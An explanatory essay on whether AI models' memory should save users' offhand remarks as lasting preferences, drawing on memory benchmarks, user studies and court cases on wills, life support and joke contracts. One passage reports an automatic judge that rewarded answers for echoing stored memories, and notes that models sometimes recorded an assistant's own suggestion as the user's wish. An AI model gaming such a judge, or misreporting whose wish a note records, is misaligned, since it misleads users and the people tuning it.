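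Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. For nine of the 12 models, an answer's self-check predicted fairly well whether the judge would find more unsupported claims in it than in that model's typical answer. A company could therefore use self-checks to decide which of its assistant's proposed notes need a closer look, but it shouldn't use the raw percentage to show that its assistant invents less than a competitor's.

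### Whose wish was it?

An assistant can also mistake someone else's suggestion or preference for the user's. Suppose it offers to put some figures in a table and the user moves on without replying. If the assistant then stores "User prefers tables", it has recorded its own suggestion as the user's preference. It can make the same mistake when a user forwards a colleague's advice or mentions a mother who can't stand long answers.

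*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 350 pairs of conversations, built from customer-service exchanges with airlines, shops and telephone companies. In each pair, the user says something directly in one conversation, while in the other the same statement comes only from the assistant or an outside source and the user never adopts it. The cases include an assistant's suggestion that might be remembered as the user's decision, and an outside suggestion that might be remembered as the user's preference. Seven models wrote notes on each conversation under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory software.

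When a user had not adopted a statement, the models left it out of their notes 74% of the time, kept it with its source intact in 8% of cases, and gave it more authority than its source allowed in 18%. Such overstatement was fairly uncommon overall, but it occurred in about two-thirds of the cases where a model kept the statement. These figures combine seven kinds of case, some of which have little to do with preferences, so they don't show how often models record an assistant's suggestion as the user's wish.

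Better instructions made overstated notes much less common. Zhan and colleagues first required the models to keep the statement, and the share of overstated notes rose to 56%. They then also asked the models to preserve who had said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The share fell to 10%, and the models still kept the statement in more than 80% of cases. In the table example, the note would become "Assistant suggested a table; user did not respond", which nobody is likely to mistake for a preference.

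### Rules for keeping a remark

A note-taker has to get other things right besides who said something. The most detailed published rules on these come from *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of long-term memory released in October. It contains 3,065 series of simulated conversations between a user and an assistant, averaging about 17 sessions each. Reference notes record what a good memory system should have kept, and nine people reviewed the material.

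The appendix gives the instructions for writing these notes. Apart from records of single events, every note has to meet four conditions.

- **Explicitness.** The message itself must state or confirm the information. The assistant's guesses don't count.
- **Correct subject.** The note must be about the person or thing that the message was about.
- **Future value.** Remembering it must be likely to change a later answer or decision.
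- **Irreplaceability.** The information must be hard to recover cheaply from public knowledge, documents or a live search.

The instructions add that signals such as the word "like", the present tense and a single complaint never prove on their own that a preference is stable. They also warn that "one emotion is not a personality", which could help keep a model from writing that someone gets anxious easily because they were anxious once.

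Under a separate rule, the note-writer must not store the literal content of jokes, venting, sarcasm or exaggeration. One of the rule's examples, a user who says a junk laptop "should be smashed", is very close to remark (c), the threat to throw a laptop out of the window over one more spreadsheet. When such a remark reveals a real attitude, the note should normally record it as an event, such as the user's frustration on that day. It can become a lasting preference only if the user separately says something explicit and meant to last.

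Storing a remark as a dated event is a sensible way to treat weak evidence. A note such as "User was fed up with spreadsheets on Tuesday" keeps the feeling and the date without recording a lasting dislike. If the user complains again in March and in June, the assistant can draw a better conclusion from the three events than from any one of them.

The rules also separate descriptions of the user from instructions to the assistant. "I prefer conclusions first" goes into the user's profile, while "from now on default to answering me in Chinese" goes on a list of requirements for the assistant. Remark (b), the request to use metric units, clearly belongs on that list.

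Remark (a), "I hate long answers", is harder to classify. It meets all four conditions, since the user states the dislike openly and it could affect many later answers. Yet it is also a single complaint in the present tense, which the instructions treat as insufficient proof of stability. Elsewhere, they count explicit statements such as "I like..." as strong candidates, with no need to wait for repetition. Two careful people could follow these rules and disagree about whether to save the remark.

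### Models miss more than they keep

Tao and colleagues compared the notes of 20 models with a set of reference notes. On average, 54% of an open model's notes matched something in the reference set (precision), and the model captured 15% of that set (recall). The averages for the four proprietary models were 61% and 18%, compared with the 16 open ones. Even the best proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured only 24% of the reference notes.

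These scores suggest that models miss far more than they keep, but they don't show that models miss five out of six preferences. Many of the reference notes record small events, such as a user asking for a summary "to be made slightly less formal". Such events don't have to meet the four conditions, and an assistant could reasonably ignore most of them. On a scale that combines precision and recall, models averaged 16% for events and 52% for lasting requirements for the assistant. Even 52% is a poor score for the statements that users most clearly mean to last.

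The 54% precision score counts the other 46% of notes as errors, but some of those may have been true statements that the reference notes left out or worded too differently for the scoring software to match. Tao and colleagues don't report separate scores for jokes, venting or exaggeration, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would store an aversion to spreadsheets after remark (c).

The simulated conversations also make small talk too easy to handle. The instructions for writing them called for digressions about television, the weather or other people's business, but said these must never reveal the user's own stable preferences or habits. A model could therefore ignore all the small talk without missing any of them. A real user telling a story about a bad date might mention that they don't drink coffee, and a model that had learned to skip such stories would miss it.

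## How do people react to what an assistant remembers?

In most of those tests, language models wrote the conversations and graded the notes, but only the person a note describes can say whether it helps or annoys them. In 2026 several research groups asked people about memories and inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants generally understood why an assistant's memory could be useful, but they were often unhappy with when and how the assistant used that information.

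### Answers with and without memory

The most direct comparison comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account to produce a profile of their habits and tastes and a list of their recent questions. They could correct the profile, and they added things they had done in the past month.

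For each question, software picked the nine memories closest to it in meaning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with those memories and one without. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to personalise. Under conservative instructions, the model could use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Under ordinary instructions, it was told to use memories where relevant, and under aggressive ones, to always look for a connection with the user's life. Participants saw the two answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

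| Participants' choice | Conservative instructions | Ordinary instructions | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with memory | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Answer without memory | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

The researchers kept 821 judgements after quality checks. With a sample that size, the gaps of about three points under conservative and ordinary instructions could easily be due to chance, but the gap of nearly 15 points under aggressive instructions is harder to explain that way.

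Under ordinary instructions, people were evenly split overall, but their preferences differed by model. They preferred the answer with memory when Claude (48.1% to 36.5%) or GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) wrote it, but clearly preferred the answer without memory when Gemini did (59.5% to 30.7%). The researchers chose the model for each question at random, so the difference probably comes from how each model used the memories.

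In one published example, a user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant. With memory, it used a note about a Spider-Man trilogy to suggest one film per evening, and the user slightly preferred that answer. Another user asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. With memory, the assistant suggested noon, when this user is usually most productive, but the user much preferred the general plan it gave without memory. Neither user gave a reason. The second may have disliked the personal touch, had plans for lunch, or found the general plan more thorough.

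These percentages don't show how often memory helps in daily use. A language model compared the candidate answers for each participant, and the study kept only the 15 pairs in which memory had made the largest difference. Memory would hardly change many everyday answers. Participants also knew that the answers differed in their use of memory, and could often have guessed which answer used it from a mention of their own habits.

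People's preferences were not very stable, either. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the judgements may have had little to do with memory. Among the strong preferences, people were most likely to choose the answer with memory when it had more headings, followed by when it was longer. The relevance of the memories was the third-best predictor, and people were less likely to choose an answer that made unwarranted assumptions about the user.

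Companies often use automatic judges to compare answers because human judges are slow and expensive. The researchers tested two automatic judges on the 291 pairs of answers that users felt strongly about. Users chose the answer with memory in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, which could see the memories, chose it in 67.2%, and Skywork, a model trained to score answers, chose it in 81.1%. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it chose the answer with memory in only 19.6% of pairs, so it had apparently been scoring answers higher for matching the memories it was given. A company that tuned an assistant with such a judge would probably teach it to bring up users' lives more often than they like.

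### Accurate, but not worth knowing

Participants in that study judged whole answers, in which memory was only one factor. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked people about individual inferences. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that inferred things they had never stated, such as their interests, habits and relationships. Each person rated six inferences they had picked themselves and six the tool had classified as especially sensitive, except for one person who had only 11, for a total of 215 inferences.

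Users rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 users felt uncomfortable about at least one inference. They were less comfortable with the idea of advertisers using the inferences (2.6) than with ChatGPT's maker using them to improve later conversations (3.75).

Users rated accuracy, usefulness and comfort separately, so Monteiro and colleagues could distinguish several kinds of problem. Twenty-two inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One came from a job description that the user had pasted into a chat and the tool had mistaken for a description of the user. Another 23 were accurate, but the user saw little use in the system having that information. One woman agreed with the tool's conclusion about how she plans but couldn't see why the tool would need it. Fifteen were accurate but uncomfortable, often because they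 touched on emotional subjects, identity or unpublished work. An inference could belong to both of the last two groups.

Surprise made discomfort much worse. Inferences that people found intrusive but unsurprising had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. Someone who has forgotten making a passing remark is likely to be surprised when the assistant mentions it, although the study did not test this.

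One participant complained that the system treated something she had mentioned once as "a large core memory", and she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Another wanted nobody to have access to their "personal life or rants". Others thought that information useful for only one task should expire when the task ended.

The researchers' tool, not ChatGPT's own memory, generated the inferences, and it selected about half of them for their sensitivity. The participants were also few, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The counts therefore show that users can distinguish these problems, but not how often ChatGPT causes each one.

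### A true memory at the wrong moment

People may be happy for an assistant to know something and still not want to hear about it today. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. The findings on memory come from eight of them, who described times when a companion remembered something, forgot it or raised it unasked.

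Two days after a low mood, one user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" Another wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things. A third would have preferred the companion not to remember a temporary mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". A fourth complained that the companion always treated them as introverted, although they were sometimes outgoing.

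The reminder about cold drinks may have been sound as a general rule, but the user had made an exception. The low mood, however, had passed, so the memory of it no longer applied.

The companion users did not object to memory itself. One liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, because the companion was following up on a shared activity without announcing that it remembered. One user wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to edit the stored list and mark entries as outdated. Guo and colleagues point out that a system could offer both controls.

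In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a participant who had just vented to a chatbot did not want it to bring up similar topics next time, and thought users should decide whether later chats could draw on such a conversation. Another participant suggested blocking some memories for a while and restoring them later, since people's feelings about a past conversation change.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 people in the United States who had told an AI something and wanted it to forget. They sorted the cases into 15 categories, which include familiar ones such as health and money, but also emotionally vulnerable disclosures and negative views of oneself. Remark (f), "I'm hopeless with forms", could count as a negative view of oneself. Some people had said more than they intended while they were distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated.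 Others had needed to share the information to get advice, and wanted the assistant to respond to it but not remember it. The study recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it doesn't show how common the wish is.

An assistant may also misjudge a user's mood. In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an emotional-support chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot estimated their feelings from their words and carried a short summary into later sessions. Its estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling was agreed fairly well with people's own ratings (a correlation of 0.68), but its estimates of how worked up they were agreed poorly (0.24). Eight participants said that it misjudged the strength of their feelings, and one distinguished venting from actually being angry. A memory that relied on such estimates could record anger that the user never felt.

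### When memory crosses into another task

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that a substantial group of interviewees thought a chatbot's memory ended with the conversation. Users who believe this may open a new chat to stop the model from following an earlier instruction. When they say "I hate long answers", they can't mean it to apply to later conversations, however general it sounds.

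Even people who know how memory works can find it intrusive. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. ChatGPT's explanation was partly that he had mentioned being there before, although a model's account of its own reasons is not reliable evidence. Memory also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken. He had to start again when he realised that the model had access to his location from earlier chats.

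Willison had also worried that an occasional silly request, such as "pretend to be a Russian Walrus", might have too much influence on later chats. He was somewhat reassured after he got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. According to the summary, he sometimes asked for entertaining personas but always expected practical content underneath. That would be a sensible way to treat remark (e), "lol, talk like a pirate forever", because it records that the user enjoys playful personas without applying the pirate voice to every later chat. He mainly objected to losing control over what the model reads before it answers. He wanted memory that stayed within a project, and OpenAI released that option in August 2025.

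In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) found a similar wish among people making software. Twenty participants from a university, not all of them experienced programmers, spent up to an hour building a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts and then gave interviews. Fourteen had saved memories, which they reviewed in private. They generally found these accurate, but several said some were outdated or came from one-off conversations that meant little to them.

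Some participants valued an assistant that kept track of a software project, but were less comfortable when it carried personal facts into unrelated conversations. "I want it to feel like a machine," one said. Others were more relaxed. One liked how ChatGPT had filled in the website with relevant background, and another was happy for it to collect information as long as it personalised the results.

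Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed some personalisation. All 13 gave examples of content, such as professional skills already in ChatGPT's memory, and none mentioned the design or the code. But when Entezami and Endres had two models generate 800 websites without memory, changing only the name and age in the request also affected the colours and the amount of code. People can complain only about effects they notice, so studies that ask about annoyance probably miss many effects of a false save.

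### The annoyance of repeating oneself

Forgetting bothers people too. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots in a four-week study of 60 adults, 30 per group. Both chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations, and one also received sleep, heart-rate and activity data from a ring the participant wore. At the end, 25.9% of the ring group and 28.6% of the other group complained that the chatbot forgot earlier conversations. In the ring group, 18.5% both praised the use of their data and wanted the chatbot to remember more of what they had told it. The ring group also praised tailored responses more often than the other group (44.4% compared with 14.3%).

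People joined the groups by answering different recruitment flyers, not by random assignment. People who discuss their stress with a chatbot every other day probably also want more continuity than people who ask it about rice. Still, people complained that the chatbots forgot things even though both already had a memory of past conversations.

A blind participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) often had to ask an app about colour and marbling when she photographed meat. She thought that once she had told the app she wanted these details, it should "remember that for the next time". This preference is lasting but narrow, since it applies only to photos of meat.

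The same person can want an assistant to remember more and to be more restrained in using what it remembers. The companion user who wanted to give permission before each use also told Guo and colleagues about having to supply the same instructions and materials again during an image-generation task. Remembering is not necessarily unsettling, either. *Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that a memory system did not make people find a robot more disturbing, though participants saw only one video and the remembered preferences were fairly favourable.

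People who wanted more memory mostly wanted the assistant to recall information within the same activity, such as in the next conversation about stress or for the next photo of meat. People who complained of too much memory more often objected to the assistant using information in a different activity or after the occasion for it had passed. This would explain how the same users can want both more memory and less, but no study has tested the explanation by moving the same memory between tasks.

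### Wrong, stale, irrelevant or unwelcome

These complaints have four main sources.

| Source of annoyance | Example |
|---|---|
| The note is wrong | A tool takes a pasted job description to be about the user |
| The note is stale | A companion still refers to a cold from weeks earlier |
| The note is true but irrelevant | A picture of a dog acquires a sign with the name of the user's town |
| The note is true but unwelcome | A companion returns to a painful experience after the user has tried to move on |

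The last two are forms of over-personalization, which means using information about a user, even if true, where it is unhelpful or unwelcome. A complaint can have more than one source. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* repeats an anecdote from the *Wall Street Journal* about a British immigrant to the United States whom ChatGPT kept sending to British-style pubs. ChatGPT presumably had his background right but was mistaken about the kind of place he wanted to drink in.

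Monteiro and colleagues collected ratings that separate wrong inferences from accurate ones that users found uncomfortable or not useful. "Not useful" is close to "irrelevant", but users were rating what the system should know, not whether a fact belonged in a particular answer. They didn't rate whether an inference had once been true, so the ratings can't be used to identify stale ones. The evidence on staleness comes mainly from interviews, which provide examples but don't show how common they are. The comparison of answers with and without memory can't reliably separate wrong, uncomfortable, irrelevant and stale notes, because participants didn't have to explain their choices. No study has sorted one set of notes into all four groups, so it isn't clear which causes the most annoyance.

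A note made from a passing remark could be wrong, stale, irrelevant or unwelcome. "User hates long answers" is wrong if the user only minded getting 900 words in reply to a yes-or-no question, and stale if they wanted brevity during a busy month that has since ended. Even if the user does prefer short answers, the note is irrelevant when they ask for a complete contract. Remark (f) may be true but still unwelcome if the assistant begins next year's tax advice with "Since you're hopeless with forms".

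Only the first two problems show that the assistant should not have kept the remark as a lasting preference, or should have dropped it by now. The other two can arise even when the user would agree with the note. General evidence that people dislike some uses of memory is therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant should save passing remarks.

None of these studies isolates people's reactions to notes made from offhand remarks. Cahyono compared chats with and without the remark about forms, but measured what models wrote, not how users felt about it. The closest evidence from people is a few comments, such as the complaint about a single mention that became a "core memory" and the objections to notes from one-off conversations. The researchers also did not record whether people meant their remarks to last when they made them, so it is hard to tell a false save from a lasting preference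 that the user has since changed.

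## How have courts decided whether a casual remark was a settled wish?

Judges have long had to decide whether someone meant a remark to last, often after the speaker had died or could no longer communicate. These disputes have involved spoken wills, life support and contracts that one side called a joke.

### A barman, a soldier and a radio officer

Under the Wills Act 1837, a will in England normally has to be in writing, with the maker's signature and two witnesses. Section 11 exempts soldiers in actual military service and sailors at sea, who can make a will just by speaking.

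*In the Estate of Knibbs, deceased. Flay v Trueman* (1962) concerned a barman on a liner who had told the head barman that if anything ever happened to him, "Iris will get anything I have got". Iris was his sister. Mr Justice Wrangham ruled that this was not a will. He held that to make a will, a speaker must mean to do more than inform the listener, and must convey "a request, explicit or implicit, to see that his wishes are acted on". The speaker doesn't have to know that he is making a will.

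ICLR's *In re Jones, Decd* (1980) reports the case of a soldier shot on patrol in Northern Ireland. On the way to hospital he said, "If I don't make it, make sure Anne gets all my stuff", and he died the next day. The court accepted this as a will in favour of Anne, his fiancée. The law firm Stephens Scown explains in *Does the verbal statement … constitute a valid Will?* that the main dispute was whether a patrol against irregular fighters counted as military service. The case is therefore weak authority on casual remarks, but the soldier's words easily pass Wrangham's test because he was asking the listener to do something and, being badly wounded, had good reason to mean it.

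*Ayling v Summers & Ors* (High Court of Justice, 2009) falls between these two cases. In 1985, a ship's radio officer, Ashley Servoz-Gavin, said to his cousin Christine, "You listen to me," and told her that if anything happened to him, his aunt Anne should have everything. In 1990, days before he left to join a ship in Bombay, he told her that this still applied and repeated it. After his death, relatives who stood to inherit argued that he had only been passing on information. Judge Peter Langan disagreed and upheld the 1990 statement as a will. He relied on the words, how seriously Servoz-Gavin spoke, his telling Christine to listen, and her being someone who would carry out his wishes.

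The barman and the radio officer said almost the same thing about their belongings, and neither explicitly told the listener to carry out his wishes. The judges distinguished the two cases largely by how each man spoke and to whom. Remark (a), "Ugh, I hate long answers", also makes no explicit request. It has no phrase like "You listen to me" or "this still applies", which would suggest that the user wants the assistant to act on the remark later.

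The barman probably did want Iris to have his belongings, although he hadn't asked anyone to make sure she got them. A court had to either treat his words as a will or disregard them, but an assistant can also store such a remark as evidence of what the user wants.

### What Mary O'Connor had said

After several strokes, Mary O'Connor, a 77-year-old widow in New York, could no longer swallow or make decisions about her treatment. Her hospital asked a court for permission to feed her through a tube. Her two daughters objected because she had often said that she didn't want anyone to keep her alive artificially. Two lower courts agreed with the daughters, but the New York Court of Appeals sided with the hospital by five votes to two (*In re Westchester County Medical Center*, 1988).

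O'Connor's remarks went back two decades. When her husband was in hospital with cancer in 1967, she told her daughter Helen that she wouldn't want to go on living if she couldn't take care of herself. She told a colleague that it was "monstrous" to keep people alive with machinery when they weren't going to get better. After her own heart failure in 1984, she said she would never want any sort of life support. Her other daughter, Joan, remembered the subject coming up in ordinary conversation, perhaps because it was on the news.

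The court required clear and convincing proof of "a firm and settled commitment" to refusing this kind of treatment in circumstances like hers. It considered how persistent and serious her statements were and what had prompted them. Chief Judge Wachtler accepted that she had made them, but thought they might be immediate reactions to other people's deaths. He added that older people "almost invariably" say they don't want to be a burden, and that repeating such a comment doesn't make it a resolve. His point is sound as a matter of evidence as well as law, because a remark that nearly everyone makes does little to distinguish people who have a lasting wish from those who don't.

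Wachtler also compared the situations O'Connor had in mind when she made her remarks with the one she was now in. Most of her remarks followed the illnesses of relatives with terminal cancer. O'Connor was conscious, had no terminal illness and could feel pain, and her doctor expected death from thirst and starvation to be painful. She had never discussed tube feeding. Both daughters admitted they didn't know what she would choose if refusing it meant a painful death.

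In a 1981 case, the same court had allowed doctors to withdraw a respirator from Brother Fox, a member of a religious order. He had discussed the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, before falling into the same condition. The court described his statements as "solemn pronouncements and not casual remarks made at some social gathering".

Wachtler thought a written statement was the best evidence, partly because people who change their minds know they have to revoke a document they signed, but may not see any need to take back something they only said. Similarly, a user who doesn't know that an assistant has saved a complaint may not see any need to retract it.

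Judge Simons, dissenting, argued that the majority demanded foresight that people don't have. He asked whether a patient would have to refuse a tube through the nose and a surgically implanted one separately. O'Connor had worked in a hospital for 20 years and had seen her husband and several other relatives through long illnesses, so he did not consider her remarks casual. She had expressed her wishes "in the only terms familiar to her", and he thought a court that required more would defeat the real wishes of most people who had told only their families. Wachtler replied that patients need not name a precise condition or treatment. But he did not explain how closely their remarks had to match their eventual circumstances, so Simons had good reason to find the standard hard to apply.

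### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in Missouri in 1983. Her parents wanted the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. About a year before the crash, she had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live unless she could live "at least halfway normally". A trial court granted the parents' request, but Missouri's Supreme Court called her remarks unreliable and reversed. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution permitted Missouri to demand clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

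In most civil cases, a party must show only that its claim is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim "highly probable", according to a definition in the New York case *Matter of Guttmacher (J.W.)*. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a higher standard still. Chief Justice Rehnquist explained that a standard of proof determines which side bears the greater risk of a mistake. If the state wrongly continued treatment, new evidence or a medical advance might allow the mistake to be corrected, but wrongly withdrawing treatment could not be undone.

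A little arithmetic shows why the standard should rise with the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a remark expresses a settled wish, *F* the harm of acting on it if it doesn't, and *M* the harm of ignoring it if it does. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring the remark has an expected harm of *pM*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If acting on a remark that wasn't a settled wish is as harmful as ignoring one that was, the remark only has to be more likely than not to express a settled wish. If acting wrongly is nine times as harmful, the probability has to exceed 90%. In the earlier example, 60% of the people who complained about a long answer wanted shorter answers in general. That would meet the ordinary civil standard but not the stricter one.

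Justice Brennan's dissent argued, in effect, that Rehnquist had set *M* too low. Brennan wrote that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable for the patient, because stopping treatment later can't undo the time she has spent in a condition she didn't want. He also objected that the rule was one-sided, since nobody had to prove that Cruzan would have wanted treatment to continue. Cruzan's housemate had described a "very serious" conversation lasting about half an hour. Like Simons, Brennan thought that few people would meet a formal standard. In a 1988 survey that the justices cited, 56% of people had told their family what they would want in an irreversible coma, but only 15% had put this in a living will.

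EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* reports that Missouri's courts later accepted new evidence and granted the family's request. Rehnquist was therefore right that this kind of mistake could be corrected, although Brennan had called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". But Cruzan could not get back the intervening time, which was Brennan's main concern.

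### A farm and a fighter jet

In contract cases, courts also consider the listener, who may have relied on what the speaker said. The Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia decided one such case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in 1954. In December 1952, W. O. Lucy was in A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for his farm. Both men had been drinking. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He had whispered to her that it was a joke. He later testified that he was "high as a Georgia pine" and had only been trying to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money.

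The court made Zehmer sell the land to Lucy. The two men had discussed the deal for at least half an hour, changed "I" to "We" so that Mrs Zehmer would be bound too, and added a condition about the title to the land. The next day Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and then hired a lawyer to check the title. The court held that a person is bound by the reasonable meaning of his words and acts, even if he was joking, unless the other side knows he was joking.

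John Leonard had less success holding PepsiCo to a television commercial. The company was offering merchandise in exchange for "Pepsi Points", which customers could buy for 10 cents each, and its commercial showed a teenager arriving at school in a Harrier fighter jet priced at 7,000,000 points. The Seattle Times' *Judge: No Harrier Jet For Seattle Consumer* (1999) reports that Leonard raised $700,000 from acquaintances and ordered the jet. Pepsi replied that the jet was "fanciful" and enclosed coupons for free drinks.

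Leonard argued that only a jury of his peers could decide whether the offer was serious. Judge Kimba Wood disagreed and ruled against him without a trial. In a passage reproduced in *3. whether the commercial was “evidently done in jest”* (2008), she wrote that humour can be tongue-in-cheek and that the commercial was obviously absurd. An appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld her decision in *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000). Only one of the three grounds it listed was that no reasonable person could have thought the jet was on offer. The others were that the commercial was not an offer of goods at all, and that the alleged contract didn't meet New York's requirements for written contracts.

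Remark (e), "lol, talk like a pirate forever", is closer to the jet case than to the farm case. It would be closer to the farm case if the user had spent half an hour in the settings deciding which topics called for pirate speech. Even then, an assistant shouldn't adopt the contract rule in full. Courts hold people to deals they meant as jokes in order to protect people like Lucy, who had made arrangements relying on the deal. An assistant loses nothing if the user was joking, so it should base its first guess on the reasonable meaning of the remark and drop that guess as soon as the user says otherwise.

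### Six questions for a remark

The judges' reasons can be turned into six questions for an assistant.

| Question | Case in which it mattered | How it applies to a user's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker want the listener to act on it? | Knibbs | "I don't drink coffee" in a story about a date only gives information |
| How solemn and specific was it? | Brother Fox | "Use metric units" names what to do, while "I hate long answers" gives no length |
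| Did the speaker repeat it? | Servoz-Gavin | "As I said last month, keep recipes short" confirms an earlier wish |
| Does it fit the later situation? | O'Connor | A complaint about a yes-or-no question fits a mortgage explanation poorly |
| How would a reasonable listener take it? | Lucy and Leonard | "lol" next to "forever" suggests a joke |
| How grave would a mistake be? | Cruzan | A wrong unit is a nuisance, while a missing safety warning can be dangerous |

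How strongly a repeated remark suggests a settled wish depends on what prompted it. When Servoz-Gavin referred back to what he had said five years earlier, he showed that he remembered it and stood by it. O'Connor's remarks mostly followed a new illness or death, so each could have been a fresh reaction. Similarly, a user who complains after every 900-word answer may be reacting to each answer. A user who asks for brevity before the assistant has written anything is more likely to have a settled preference.

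Judges can ask these questions and still disagree. In O'Connor's case, they had sworn testimony from three people who knew her well, but they split over whether her remarks were serious and specific enough. An assistant that has only a single typed sentence to judge will probably be wrong fairly often.

### Where the comparison fails

The courts in the will and life-support cases had to interpret old remarks because they could no longer ask the speakers what they meant. An assistant can usually ask, since the user is still in the conversation, so it doesn't have to settle every doubtful case from the words alone. Zehmer could testify about what he had meant, but by then he had a reason to lie because he stood to lose his farm. A user has little reason to lie about whether they like short answers.

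Most of an assistant's mistakes also do far less harm than the loss of a farm or a life, so it doesn't need clear and convincing evidence before giving a recipe in grams. But the stakes depend on where the assistant later uses a preference. In Cahyono's experiment, a harmless-looking preference for short answers led models to leave out essential points, including safety warnings. An assistant could therefore apply a remark to recipes on modest evidence, but require stronger evidence before using it to shorten advice about a petrol generator.

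A saved note can also be deleted, which removes much of Rehnquist's reason for a strict standard. Simons and Brennan's objection, that people mostly speak informally, still applies. Few of the saved notes in the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues studied followed a detectable request, so an assistant that waited for solemn pronouncements would probably learn little about its users. But deletion helps only if the user notices that a remark was wrongly saved, which is often hard.

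## When should an assistant save, ask or let a remark pass?

When a user says "Ugh, I hate long answers" and the assistant shortens its next answer, it still has to decide whether to remember the remark. A company can choose among three broad policies: saving only what users ask the assistant to save, inferring preferences in the background, or treating a remark as provisional until further evidence supports it.

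### Three policies

Saving only on request gives users the most control. They know what the assistant has stored because they asked for it. The assistant should rarely save a preference by mistake, since a complaint made on a bad afternoon doesn't become a rule that the user discovers months later.

The policy depends on people asking, which they seldom do. Only 4% of the ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues traced followed a request they could detect. A request can also stay in force after it stops being useful. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to bring only peer-reviewed work, while in a mood in which restrictions felt rigorous. Much of the most useful work in the field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, which the tool left out for months. Nothing looked like an error, but colleagues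 kept sending papers that the tool should have found.

The best argument for inferring preferences in the background is that people reveal what they want without stating it formally. Judge Simons made this point about Mary O'Connor's remarks on life support, and it applies even more to chat, where hardly anyone writes rules about answer length. A background process can also compare many conversations, and a user's requests for a summary after each of ten long reports are better evidence than most single remarks. However, inferring preferences this way also leads to more false saves.

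Under the third policy, the assistant keeps a dated record of the remark and what prompted it, but doesn't use the record to change later answers until other evidence supports it. DyadMem's rules treat venting in roughly this way. The record stores the preference separately from the assistant's confidence in it, as Hu and colleagues' television model does.

Holding remarks has drawbacks as well. A user who complains once and then puts up with long answers may never get shorter ones. Someone who doesn't want their rants kept may object to a dated record of one, even if it never affects an answer. The assistant also has to make sure the record doesn't affect its answers. In Cahyono's experiment, DeepSeek left out more essential information after reading its own notes from a chat in which the user had mentioned being anxious. It would be safer to store provisional records where the model that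 writes the answers can't read them.

The three policies treat the six remarks differently.

| Remark | Current conversation | Save on request | Infer in the background | Hold as provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Ugh, I hate long answers" | Shorten the answer | Saves nothing | May save "prefers short answers" | Records one complaint and its cause |
| (b) "From now on, use metric units" | Use metric | Saves it | Saves it | Saves it at once |
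| (c) The threat to the laptop | Sympathise, or offer another format | Saves nothing | May save "dislikes spreadsheets" | Records frustration on that day |
| (d) "I'm off coffee this week" | Leave out coffee | Saves nothing | May save "doesn't drink coffee" | Keeps it until the week ends |
| (e) "lol, talk like a pirate forever" | Talk like a pirate | May save pirate speech | May save "enjoys playful personas" | Waits for a second request on another day |
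| (f) "I'm hopeless with forms" | Be patient with this form | Saves nothing | May save a trait | Waits to see whether the difficulty returns |

All three policies handle (b) well, because a standing instruction needs no further evidence that it should last. Even under the supposedly safest policy, saving on request, an assistant has to recognise a joke, because the pirate remark is phrased as a request to save something. Background inference does best on (e) if it draws the modest conclusion about Willison in ChatGPT's summary, and worst on (f) if it treats an apology as evidence of a trait.

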